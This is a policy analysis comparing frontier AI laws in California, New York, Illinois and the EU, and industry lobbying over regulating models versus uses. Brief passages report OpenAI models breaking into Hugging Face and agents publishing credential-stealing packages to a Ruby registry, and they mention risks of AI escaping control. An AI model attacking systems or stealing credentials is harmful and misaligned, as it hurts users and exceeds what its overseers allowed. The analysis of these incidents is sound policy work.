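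Governments took up the idea within weeks. Britain's guidance for the Bletchley summit listed "responsible capability scaling" first among its safety processes. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. However, each company would choose its own thresholds, and no government could punish a breach.

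### SB 1047

California came close to making the promise binding. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others of similar ability. The bill itself defined the dangerous abilities, such as helping to create a weapon that could cause mass casualties. Before training a model, a developer would have had to either establish that it could reasonably rule out those abilities or adopt safeguards, including a way to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to certify its compliance to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, and the attorney general could have sued before anyone was harmed.

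Anthropic wrote to the legislature in July that it would support the bill only with amendments. It argued that safety practices were changing too fast for the state to enforce particular ones in advance. It preferred that each developer write its own safety plan, with courts judging the plan's quality if a catastrophe followed. Wiener accepted much of this in August. The amended bill dropped the new agency and the perjury clause, and the attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices before actual harm or an imminent threat. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance".

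The bill kept two strong provisions. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required them to hire an independent auditor every year. The legislature passed it in essentially this form at the end of August.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but added, "we are not certain of this". The AI Now Institute calls this hedged support from a company that had first opposed the bill. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted the federal government to deal with such risks. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported it. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned Newsom about the effect on California's "innovation economy".

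Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticized it for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. This is the usual argument for use-based rules, so he was evidently still aware of the alternatives.

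### What California passed instead

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. None of the three worked for a leading frontier developer, but Li had co-founded an AI company and had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess their models, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. It endorsed no particular bill, but it gave legislators a way to return to frontier AI, starting with disclosure.

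Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Its sponsors were the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, published safety plan, whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the duty of reasonable care and the shutdown requirement. It also does not require audits, although a summer 2025 version would have required them from 2030. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version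 of SB 53.

SB 53 did not address the objections in Newsom's veto message. Like the bill he vetoed, it covers only the largest models, and it gives no more weight to where people use them. Colorado's AI law, by contrast, covers "high-risk" systems. SB 53 placed a much lighter burden on developers, which suggests that Newsom cared more about the burden than the framing. A more generous reading is that he could reasonably accept the same flaw in SB 53 because a badly aimed disclosure rule does less damage than a badly aimed ban.

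### A duty to follow one's own policy

SB 53's main duties fall on developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the compute figure comes from Biden's executive order. The threshold counts computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not computation used to answer questions. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold has to publish some basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but does not need a framework.

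Under the central duty, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include how the company defines and assesses "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The framework must also cover how the company secures model weights and handles risks from using models internally.

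The law therefore requires a developer's framework to cover certain topics but leaves most of the substance to the developer. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model makes novices five times better at planning a biological attack. If a test shows a sixfold improvement and the company releases the model without the safeguards, it has broken the law. If its framework had set the threshold at ten, the same release would have been lawful. The company can also change the figure, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

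Companies change these policies. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that dropped its central promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued. SB 53 was already in force, but it allows a developer to weaken its framework if it does so openly.

SB 53 still imposes some requirements of its own. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. Before SB 53, a company could abandon a voluntary promise without telling anyone, and it risked little more than embarrassment if a journalist found out.

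The legislature did define "catastrophic" risk, one of the few things it decided. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Sixty separate deaths after bad medical advice from a chatbot would not meet this definition, nor would a million unfair rejections by hiring software.

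### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It prohibited deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). An earlier draft published by the New York State Senate also required annual audits and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

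Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators had agreed to change it. She objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how they replaced much of the text with California's. The new text is more specific about what developers must publish, but it no longer forbids them from releasing a model that is too dangerous.

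New York tightened California's version a little. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules and ask for more information.

The legislature also recorded where the idea came from. The findings in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them gave the public enough information. Another finding, that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", closely follows the wording of the California experts' report. The findings thus include both sources of the law, the companies' own practice and a justification from academics.

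Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same "core regulatory template". The main difference is that large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The table compares the three laws with the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
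|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The developer, subject to a duty of reasonable care | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who judges whether a model has crossed one | The developer, with a yearly audit of compliance | The developer | The developer | The developer, with a yearly audit of compliance |
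| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| What the developer publishes | Safety plan and audit report, with redactions | Framework, and a risk summary for each new model | The same as in California | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

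All three laws penalize a developer for failing to follow its own framework, and only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties. California's version is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could face it. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, because the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train.

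The compute threshold may matter more over time. Only a handful of models exceed it today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. From 2027, California's technology department will recommend updates to the state law's definitions each year, as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains.

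### What an audit can check

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor will have access to unredacted documents and will report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audits as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work.

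An audit is an improvement because outsiders otherwise have to take the company's word for what it did. In the bioweapon example, an auditor could discover that the company had recorded a sixfold improvement and ignored it. The auditor could not fault the company for choosing a threshold of ten, since the law sets no standard for thresholds. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as firms do for their financial accounts, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired some reason to be lenient.

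NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, opposed the audits in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), arguing that frontier safety had no recognised standards or certified auditors and predicting that the audits would be "theater". John Curran, a Republican senator, objected that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators then required auditors to have demonstrated competence, but the law still relies on "generally accepted auditing standards" that, according to NetChoice, do not exist yet. Someone will have to write them before 2028, and developers will be well placed to help.

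### Did developers oppose the idea or being bound by it?

The leading developers' objections to SB 1047 were mostly about who could enforce it and when. Anthropic wanted to keep the choice of safety practices with companies until something went wrong, and OpenAI wanted a federal rule. Both had signed the Seoul commitments three months earlier, so neither could easily argue that capability thresholds were the wrong basis for a safety policy. (Some investors and start-ups did reject model-level rules altogether.)

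By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting a binding law. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that both testified for SB 315, including its audit requirement, and that Anthropic was among those who asked for amendments. The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit and that the bill created no civil liability, and they postponed the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert does not say who asked for which change, so Anthropic may have asked for the stricter ones.

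According to Schweikert, legislators were also trying to create a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of AI start-ups, complained that the audits violated the principle that three states would follow the same framework, which he said "we set out at the very beginning". This is good evidence that companies worked for uniform state laws, but weaker evidence that they wanted lenient ones, since a company that operates everywhere would rather follow one strict rule than three different ones.

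Legislators' conduct is hard to reconcile with cognitive capture. In both California and New York, they passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which would have let a court overrule a company's judgement. Legislators who could see safety only as developers did are unlikely to have written such a ban. Neither ban became law once the bills reached the governors, after heavy lobbying in California's case. Ordinary political pressure and worries about the local economy explain this at least as well as any change in how officials understood AI.

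State officials in general seem little preoccupied with catastrophe. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from 18 state AI committees and found that the reports consistently emphasised benefits over risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and vaguely. Industry might also have influenced this enthusiasm, but it differs from the message of frontier safety policies.

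The capture reading is more convincing for what all three laws have in common. Once the bans were gone, legislators still had to decide what to require of developers, and they turned to what the leading ones were already doing. This was defensible, because governments often turn good practice into law to bring laggards up to standard, and in 2025 no state agency had the expertise to defend a threshold of its own. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this looks like weak capture at most, because the public is better off with these laws than with none. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that the real question was whether such modest rules would lead to stronger ones or "get locked in as the long-term norm".

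A bill in Congress, summarised in Rep. Trahan's office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), would have a new official in the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and license the organisations that verify them. Depending on how the official used that power, the government could tell a developer that its threshold was too high, which none of the three state laws clearly allows.

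## The European Union: a law about uses that gained rules for models

California, New York and Illinois wrote their frontier laws about models from the start. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, instead based a company's duties on what its system was for when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024. They did so after OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had lobbied to keep the strictest duties away from such models, which counts against the view that model-level rules were the industry's idea.

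### A law sorted by use

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives examples of each. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, deciding who can have a loan and sorting job applicants' CVs, are legal but carry heavy duties. Some other systems carry only a duty of disclosure. People using a chatbot, for example, must be told that they are talking to a machine. Most AI systems, such as spam filters, fall into the lowest level and carry no special duties.

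Large language models have no single use, so they fit this scheme as badly as they fit Britain's plan for sector rules. If a model counted as high-risk because it could be used in hiring, its developer would have to meet the full set of duties for everything the model did. If only the hiring tool counted as high-risk, the small firm that built it would have to vouch for a model it had not trained and could not inspect.

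### How general-purpose models got in

The Council of the EU, in which national governments negotiate, agreed its version on 6 December 2022. Some high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose systems that other companies might build into high-risk ones, but not directly. According to *Council of EU* (2022), the Commission would first have to consult, assess the impact and write a further act on how to apply them. The Council also narrowed the high-risk group by excluding systems unlikely to do serious harm.

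WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a law firm's commentary, called the Council's position more business-friendly than the Commission's draft. The employers' federation BusinessEurope still objected that the Council's high-risk categories were too wide and that its broad rules for general-purpose AI went against the logic of the Act.

ChatGPT came out six days before the Council's agreement, too late to have prompted these provisions. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes Commission records, obtained by TIME, showing that three OpenAI employees had already met Commission officials in June 2022. The employees told the officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk.

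In September OpenAI sent the Commission and Council a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT's model, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company described its safeguards and seemed to suggest that they were a reason to keep its models out of the high-risk category. It opposed an amendment that would have made a generative system high-risk if its output could pass for a human's. It also wanted exceptions within hiring and education, such as software that drafts job descriptions or writes exam questions for a person to check.

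Legislators dropped the amendment and added an exemption for systems that merely help a person decide. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The lobbying may well have worked, but Google and Microsoft had made the same general case, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI contributed. The records are better evidence of lobbying than of cognitive capture. According to a Commission source, officials left the June meeting with the impression that OpenAI, like other big technology companies, feared "overregulation". Since they could describe the company's interest this plainly, they probably had not mistaken it for their own.

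The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reports. Its text created a separate category for foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition, which did not mention danger or how a model ranked against others. The text was circulating in May, two months before the paper that tied "frontier AI" to danger. Stanford academics had coined the term "foundation model" in 2021.

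Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that a foundation model would not be high-risk by default, but its developer would have to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose the use of copyrighted training material, among other duties. Perrigo describes this as a smaller handful of requirements. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* calls the May draft "extremely far-reaching" and predicts that models such as GPT-3 would probably have had to leave the market. These descriptions can both be right, since the duties were lighter than those for high-risk systems but still much heavier than having no duties.

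OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the separate category. Sam Altman was less supportive of the law as a whole. In May 2023, shortly after calling for AI licensing before the US Congress, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

### Three governments object

Parliament and the Council then had to agree on a single text. Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, proposed rules that would be stricter for some models than for others. At a technical meeting around 10 November, France and Germany led a revolt against this approach. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser, recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock,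 AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that as he left the room he would have given the law a "maybe 0% or 10%" chance of passing.

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated an alternative, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises. They wanted a code of conduct for models instead of duties in the Act. Each developer would publish a data sheet with technical information, the results of bias studies and the model's intended uses. A company that broke the code would face no penalty at first, and sanctions could follow only after repeated breaches. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that an impact assessment would have to precede any sanctions. A Parliament official told Euractiv that the proposal was "a declaration of war".

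The three governments appealed to the principle behind the 2021 draft. In a paper quoted by TechInformed, they claimed that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Fortune (2023) pointed out that under their plan, the stricter rules could apply to the ChatGPT app but not to GPT-4, the model underneath. Fortune suspected that the governments were more concerned with their own companies than with American ones. Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, a German developer, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, led lobbying for Mistral, a French developer he had co-founded. The governments may also have feared that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American models, which is a defensible public reason for taking the same side as these companies.

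Negotiators were still deadlocked on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. They reached a deal in a long session that began on 6 December. The deal kept binding duties for general-purpose models but reserved the heavier ones for the most capable. This presumably suited Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose models had taken much less computation to train than OpenAI's. Self-regulation survived in a smaller role, as a voluntary Code of Practice that spells out the duties and gives developers a way to show compliance.

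### What "systemic risk" means

Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their models, give companies that build on them the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model falls into this category if technical assessment shows that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models'. The category therefore depends on how a model compares with others. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to qualify, but the threshold only helps identify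 likely members. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can change the figure.

Developers of these models must test them, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Seven companies had promised the White House similar testing and security in July 2023. The Code of Practice singles out four dangers: hacking, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies' own safety frameworks cover much of the same ground.

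The enforcement powers go well beyond company practice. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The highest fine in the American state laws on frontier AI is $3 million.

Legislators added the model duties to a law about systems without adapting all of its definitions. Its definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that "property" seems to mean physical objects. Someone reading the definition literally could therefore have concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

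The Commission's non-binding guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI reported the attack. It did not report an episode that May in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials. It is also unclear how far the reporting duty covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

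### One hiring tool under both sets of rules

Suppose an American developer trains a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, a software firm in Lyon builds a CV-sorting tool on it, and a Spanish supermarket chain uses the tool to shortlist cashiers.

The American developer has to follow the rules for models. It has to tell the Lyon firm what the model can and cannot do, and test the model for systemic risks. If it finds that the model could help criminals break into a power company's network, it has to reduce that risk. It has no specific duty to check how the model ranks cashiers, and may not know that anyone uses the model for this.

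The Lyon firm has most of the high-risk duties. It has to identify risks to applicants, examine its data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the tool so that a person can oversee and overrule it. If the tool marks down people with gaps in their employment, and most of those people are mothers, the firm is supposed to notice and correct it. The supermarket has to put a competent person in charge of the tool and tell applicants that it is using AI. A rejected applicant can ask the supermarket to explain the tool's part in the decision.

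Neither set of duties could replace the other. Testing for bioweapons would not reveal the bias against mothers, and the Lyon firm could do little about the model's skill at hacking. The two sets of duties also depend on each other. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the Lyon firm might be able to measure it and compensate, but it cannot retrain the model and needs good documentation from the developer.

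The Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on the model, and a national authority enforces those on the tool. If the American developer had also built the tool, the AI Office would generally supervise both. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refined the rule that provides for this.

In December 2026, however, the cashiers have none of the AI Act's high-risk protections, because its duties for hiring tools do not apply for another year. Discrimination and data protection law still cover the cashiers.

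### What applies now

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them were due to start. The table combines dates from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated.

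| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight bans, including social scoring | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | No change |
| The AI Office's powers to enforce the model duties | August 2026 | No change |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | August 2026 | No change |
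| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

All the rules in the table down to the new ban now apply. The delay may last longer than the table shows. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027 can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

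Cooley reports that industry and member states had raised serious concerns about the timetable. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act treats a company that meets the official standards as complying with the law, and the Commission had asked two private standards bodies to write them. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

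### Did the model rules push out the use rules?

The missing standards do not fully explain why the model duties began on time while the high-risk duties were delayed. Models had no official standards either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliament. The Commission pointed developers to the Code of Practice instead. Legislators could have tried a similar stopgap for hiring tools, but it would have been harder to run. The model duties fall on relatively few companies and a single office enforces them, while the high-risk duties cover far more companies, and some countries had not yet set up the authorities to supervise them.

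Industry fought both the law's rules for uses and its rules for models. BusinessEurope objected to both, and OpenAI wanted exceptions for some hiring software as well as for its models. Ordinary resistance to expensive rules is therefore enough to explain the delay, without supposing that frontier risk had distracted officials from discrimination in hiring. Legislators also remained somewhat interested in uses while writing the omnibus. They added the ban on sexual images and refused a Commission proposal to let companies skip registration when they decide for themselves that a system is exempt from the high-risk rules.

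Ruschemeier (2026), in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, sees capture in the omnibus. She argues that large technology companies produce so much of the research on AI that officials have come to depend on it and to accept the claim that regulation hinders innovation. She also objects that private standards bodies delayed a democratically adopted law by missing their deadlines. She grants that geopolitics, shifting majorities and economic trends contributed too. Believing that regulation hinders innovation is quite different from fearing dangerous models, although the same companies may encourage both.

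Officials could also have come to dislike the high-risk rules without influence from companies. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that these rules demand too much and that the omnibus gave Brussels more time but made mostly cosmetic changes.

The model tier replaced an earlier plan for regulating models, not the regulation of uses. In 2022 legislators were considering high-risk duties for general-purpose systems, and the Council's text would have applied some of them. OpenAI supported replacing that plan with a separate category that had its own duties. The change made sense because a duty such as human oversight of decisions means little for a model with no set purpose, but it also spared developers a heavier burden. Their support for the separate category is therefore weak evidence that they wanted model-level rules, because by then the alternative might have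 been worse for them.

### Whose idea did officials adopt?

The EU did not get its model tier from developers. Governments were already drafting rules for general-purpose AI while OpenAI was asking them to hold back, and Parliament took its category from academics. Parliament then insisted on binding duties despite opposition from the governments of the EU's three largest countries. These events are hard to reconcile with a simple version of cognitive capture.

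The charge fits the content of the duties better. By December 2023, the companies' promises to the White House, the Bletchley summit and President Biden's order had made testing for dangerous abilities look like the normal way to oversee advanced models. Negotiators needed a deal before the 2024 elections and had few other approaches to copy. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, yet the four dangers the Code of Practice singles out are mostly those already associated with frontier risk. That may reflect the companies' influence, the views of the independent experts who helped write the Code, or a reasonable judgement about what a developer can test.

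Officials repeated companies' arguments for regulating uses most openly in the French, German and Italian paper. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had good commercial reasons to prefer this approach, because they built models. A company that sold hiring software would have had reason to want models regulated instead.

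## The rival industry position: regulate uses, not models

In May 2023 a US Senate committee heard two technology companies give conflicting advice. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted the government to license the most capable models. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked for rules on specific uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself", according to the Washington Examiner's *IBM executive to ask Congress for 'precision regulation' of artificial intelligence*. Anyone who says officials adopted the industry's idea of AI risk therefore has to say which part of the industry they mean.

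### Who wants rules for uses

IBM calls its approach "precision regulation", a phrase its policy staff began promoting in about 2020. In *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, the company opposed banning a whole technology and wanted restrictions to depend on who uses it and for what. A phone that recognises its owner, for example, might need lighter rules than a police camera that searches a crowd. Montgomery and Rossi (2023), in *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security*, applied the same reasoning to AI in general and proposed the strongest controls for the uses most likely to harm society.

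IBM sells AI and other technology to businesses, including banks. Its Asia-Pacific head told the Taipei Times (2024) that Taiwan should regulate the use of technology, not its development. On the same trip, he met IBM's main banking clients. If a law set standards for AI in lending, much of the work would fall on the bank that makes the loans. Some would still fall on IBM, since its own framework distinguishes the companies that provide AI systems from those that own them and considers both, as VentureBeat reports. But IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has pointed out that existing rules for banking, healthcare and telecoms already cover AI, according to PYMNTS. In those markets, precision regulation might require little that IBM's customers don't already do.

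The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in start-ups, makes its case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). The paper compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who hurts a person with a hammer, but it has no special rules for how people make hammers. Perault also argues that rules for models would protect the biggest developers from competition, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated law and a start-up cannot.

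New rules on how AI is used would also burden some start-ups, such as those that sell hiring software, and a16z is not keen on those rules either. Perault says existing laws forbid most harmful conduct, whether or not it involves AI. He wants governments to train prosecutors and enforce those laws, and to add new ones only where there is evidence of a gap.

"Regulate uses" can therefore mean two different things. Under IBM's version, a government can set requirements in advance for risky uses, as the EU did in its AI Act. Under a16z's version, the government mostly punishes people after they break existing laws, so a legislator who accepts the slogan without asking which version is meant could end up passing no new law.

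Even a16z, a prominent opponent of model-level rules, accepts some model-level policy. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, it proposes that developers disclose basic facts about their more powerful models, such as the languages they support. It also suggests that a federal office could test whether models can help with biological or nuclear attacks or evade human control. These dangers were central to the frontier papers of 2023. The firm thus accepts much of those papers' description of the problem and objects mainly to the duties that others derive from it.

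Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells models to banks, telecoms networks and defence ministries. On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, Cohere published a reply by its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, titled *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but accused a few Silicon Valley companies of forming a "cartel" to write them.

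Gomez compared their plans to the treatment of credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it officially recognised three agencies, but it published no criteria that would let others qualify. The agencies, which took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis. The comparison is a good warning about official evaluators, but it applies equally to auditors of hiring software and of frontier models, so it doesn't settle whether to regulate uses or models.

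Cohere has categorized itself in different ways. Gomez told Axios (2023) that companies selling AI to businesses need different rules from those serving consumers. Any stricter consumer rules would then fall on companies such as OpenAI. A month later, in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Cohere described itself to senators as a "frontier foundational model developer". It later published its own "Frontier Model Framework" (Cohere, 2025). By June 2026, Gomez was warning that renting AI from foreign providers was a national security risk (Nolan, 2026). This may be true, but the argument also helps Cohere sell its products, since it is a Canadian company whose largest rivals are American.

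### What five large developers ask for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five large model developers. The table summarises the findings. Microsoft's entries come mainly from a 2023 document, so they are a weaker guide to its present position.

| | Before a model's release | Outside audits | State and federal roles |
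|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new federal agency tests models and can block dangerous ones | Yes, with measures such as random assignment to keep assessors independent | State laws stand unless Congress passes one at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal |
| OpenAI | CAISI becomes the main testing body; no position on whether it could stop a release | Yes, as a requirement of state laws | State laws lead towards a national standard; Washington handles national security |
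| Google | Developers certify their own models to a new body that industry funds and government supervises | Yes, every year, at first on whether a company followed its own process | Washington handles national security; no explicit position on overriding state laws |
| Microsoft | A new regulator licenses models, and the data centres that train them | Outside testing as part of licensing | Criticises the current patchwork of rules |
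| Meta | No review; developers share partly trained models and technical staff with the government | Not mentioned | Cooperation between developers and the federal government |

None of the five bases its position mainly on regulating uses. Meta comes closest to rejecting model-level rules, since it opposes review before release and says even a month's delay could lose America its lead. But its alternative is still about models, which it would show to officials earlier, during training. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and runs its own AI products, so a release rule would delay Meta itself, while many rules for hiring or lending would fall on other companies.

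Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own computers. A use-based law would put most of the duties on their customers, so these companies have a selfish reason to favor one. Model-level rules bind them directly, but also bind smaller developers, which have fewer staff to handle compliance, and developers that publish their weights and cannot add safeguards to copies already in circulation. Nichols (2026) reports in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that the largest AI companies other than Anthropic signed a letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, wrote the letter.

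Microsoft's licensing plan would have burdened its cloud business, but a large cloud company can afford a licence more easily than a new competitor can. Google also sells models and cloud computing, and its plan would let developers certify themselves instead of waiting for an official's permission. All of these companies have conflicting commercial incentives, so their positions alone don't show their motives.

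### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from building ever better successors without a break.
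- The government would have a role in setting the pace of frontier development.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The government could also block a model's training or release. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit.

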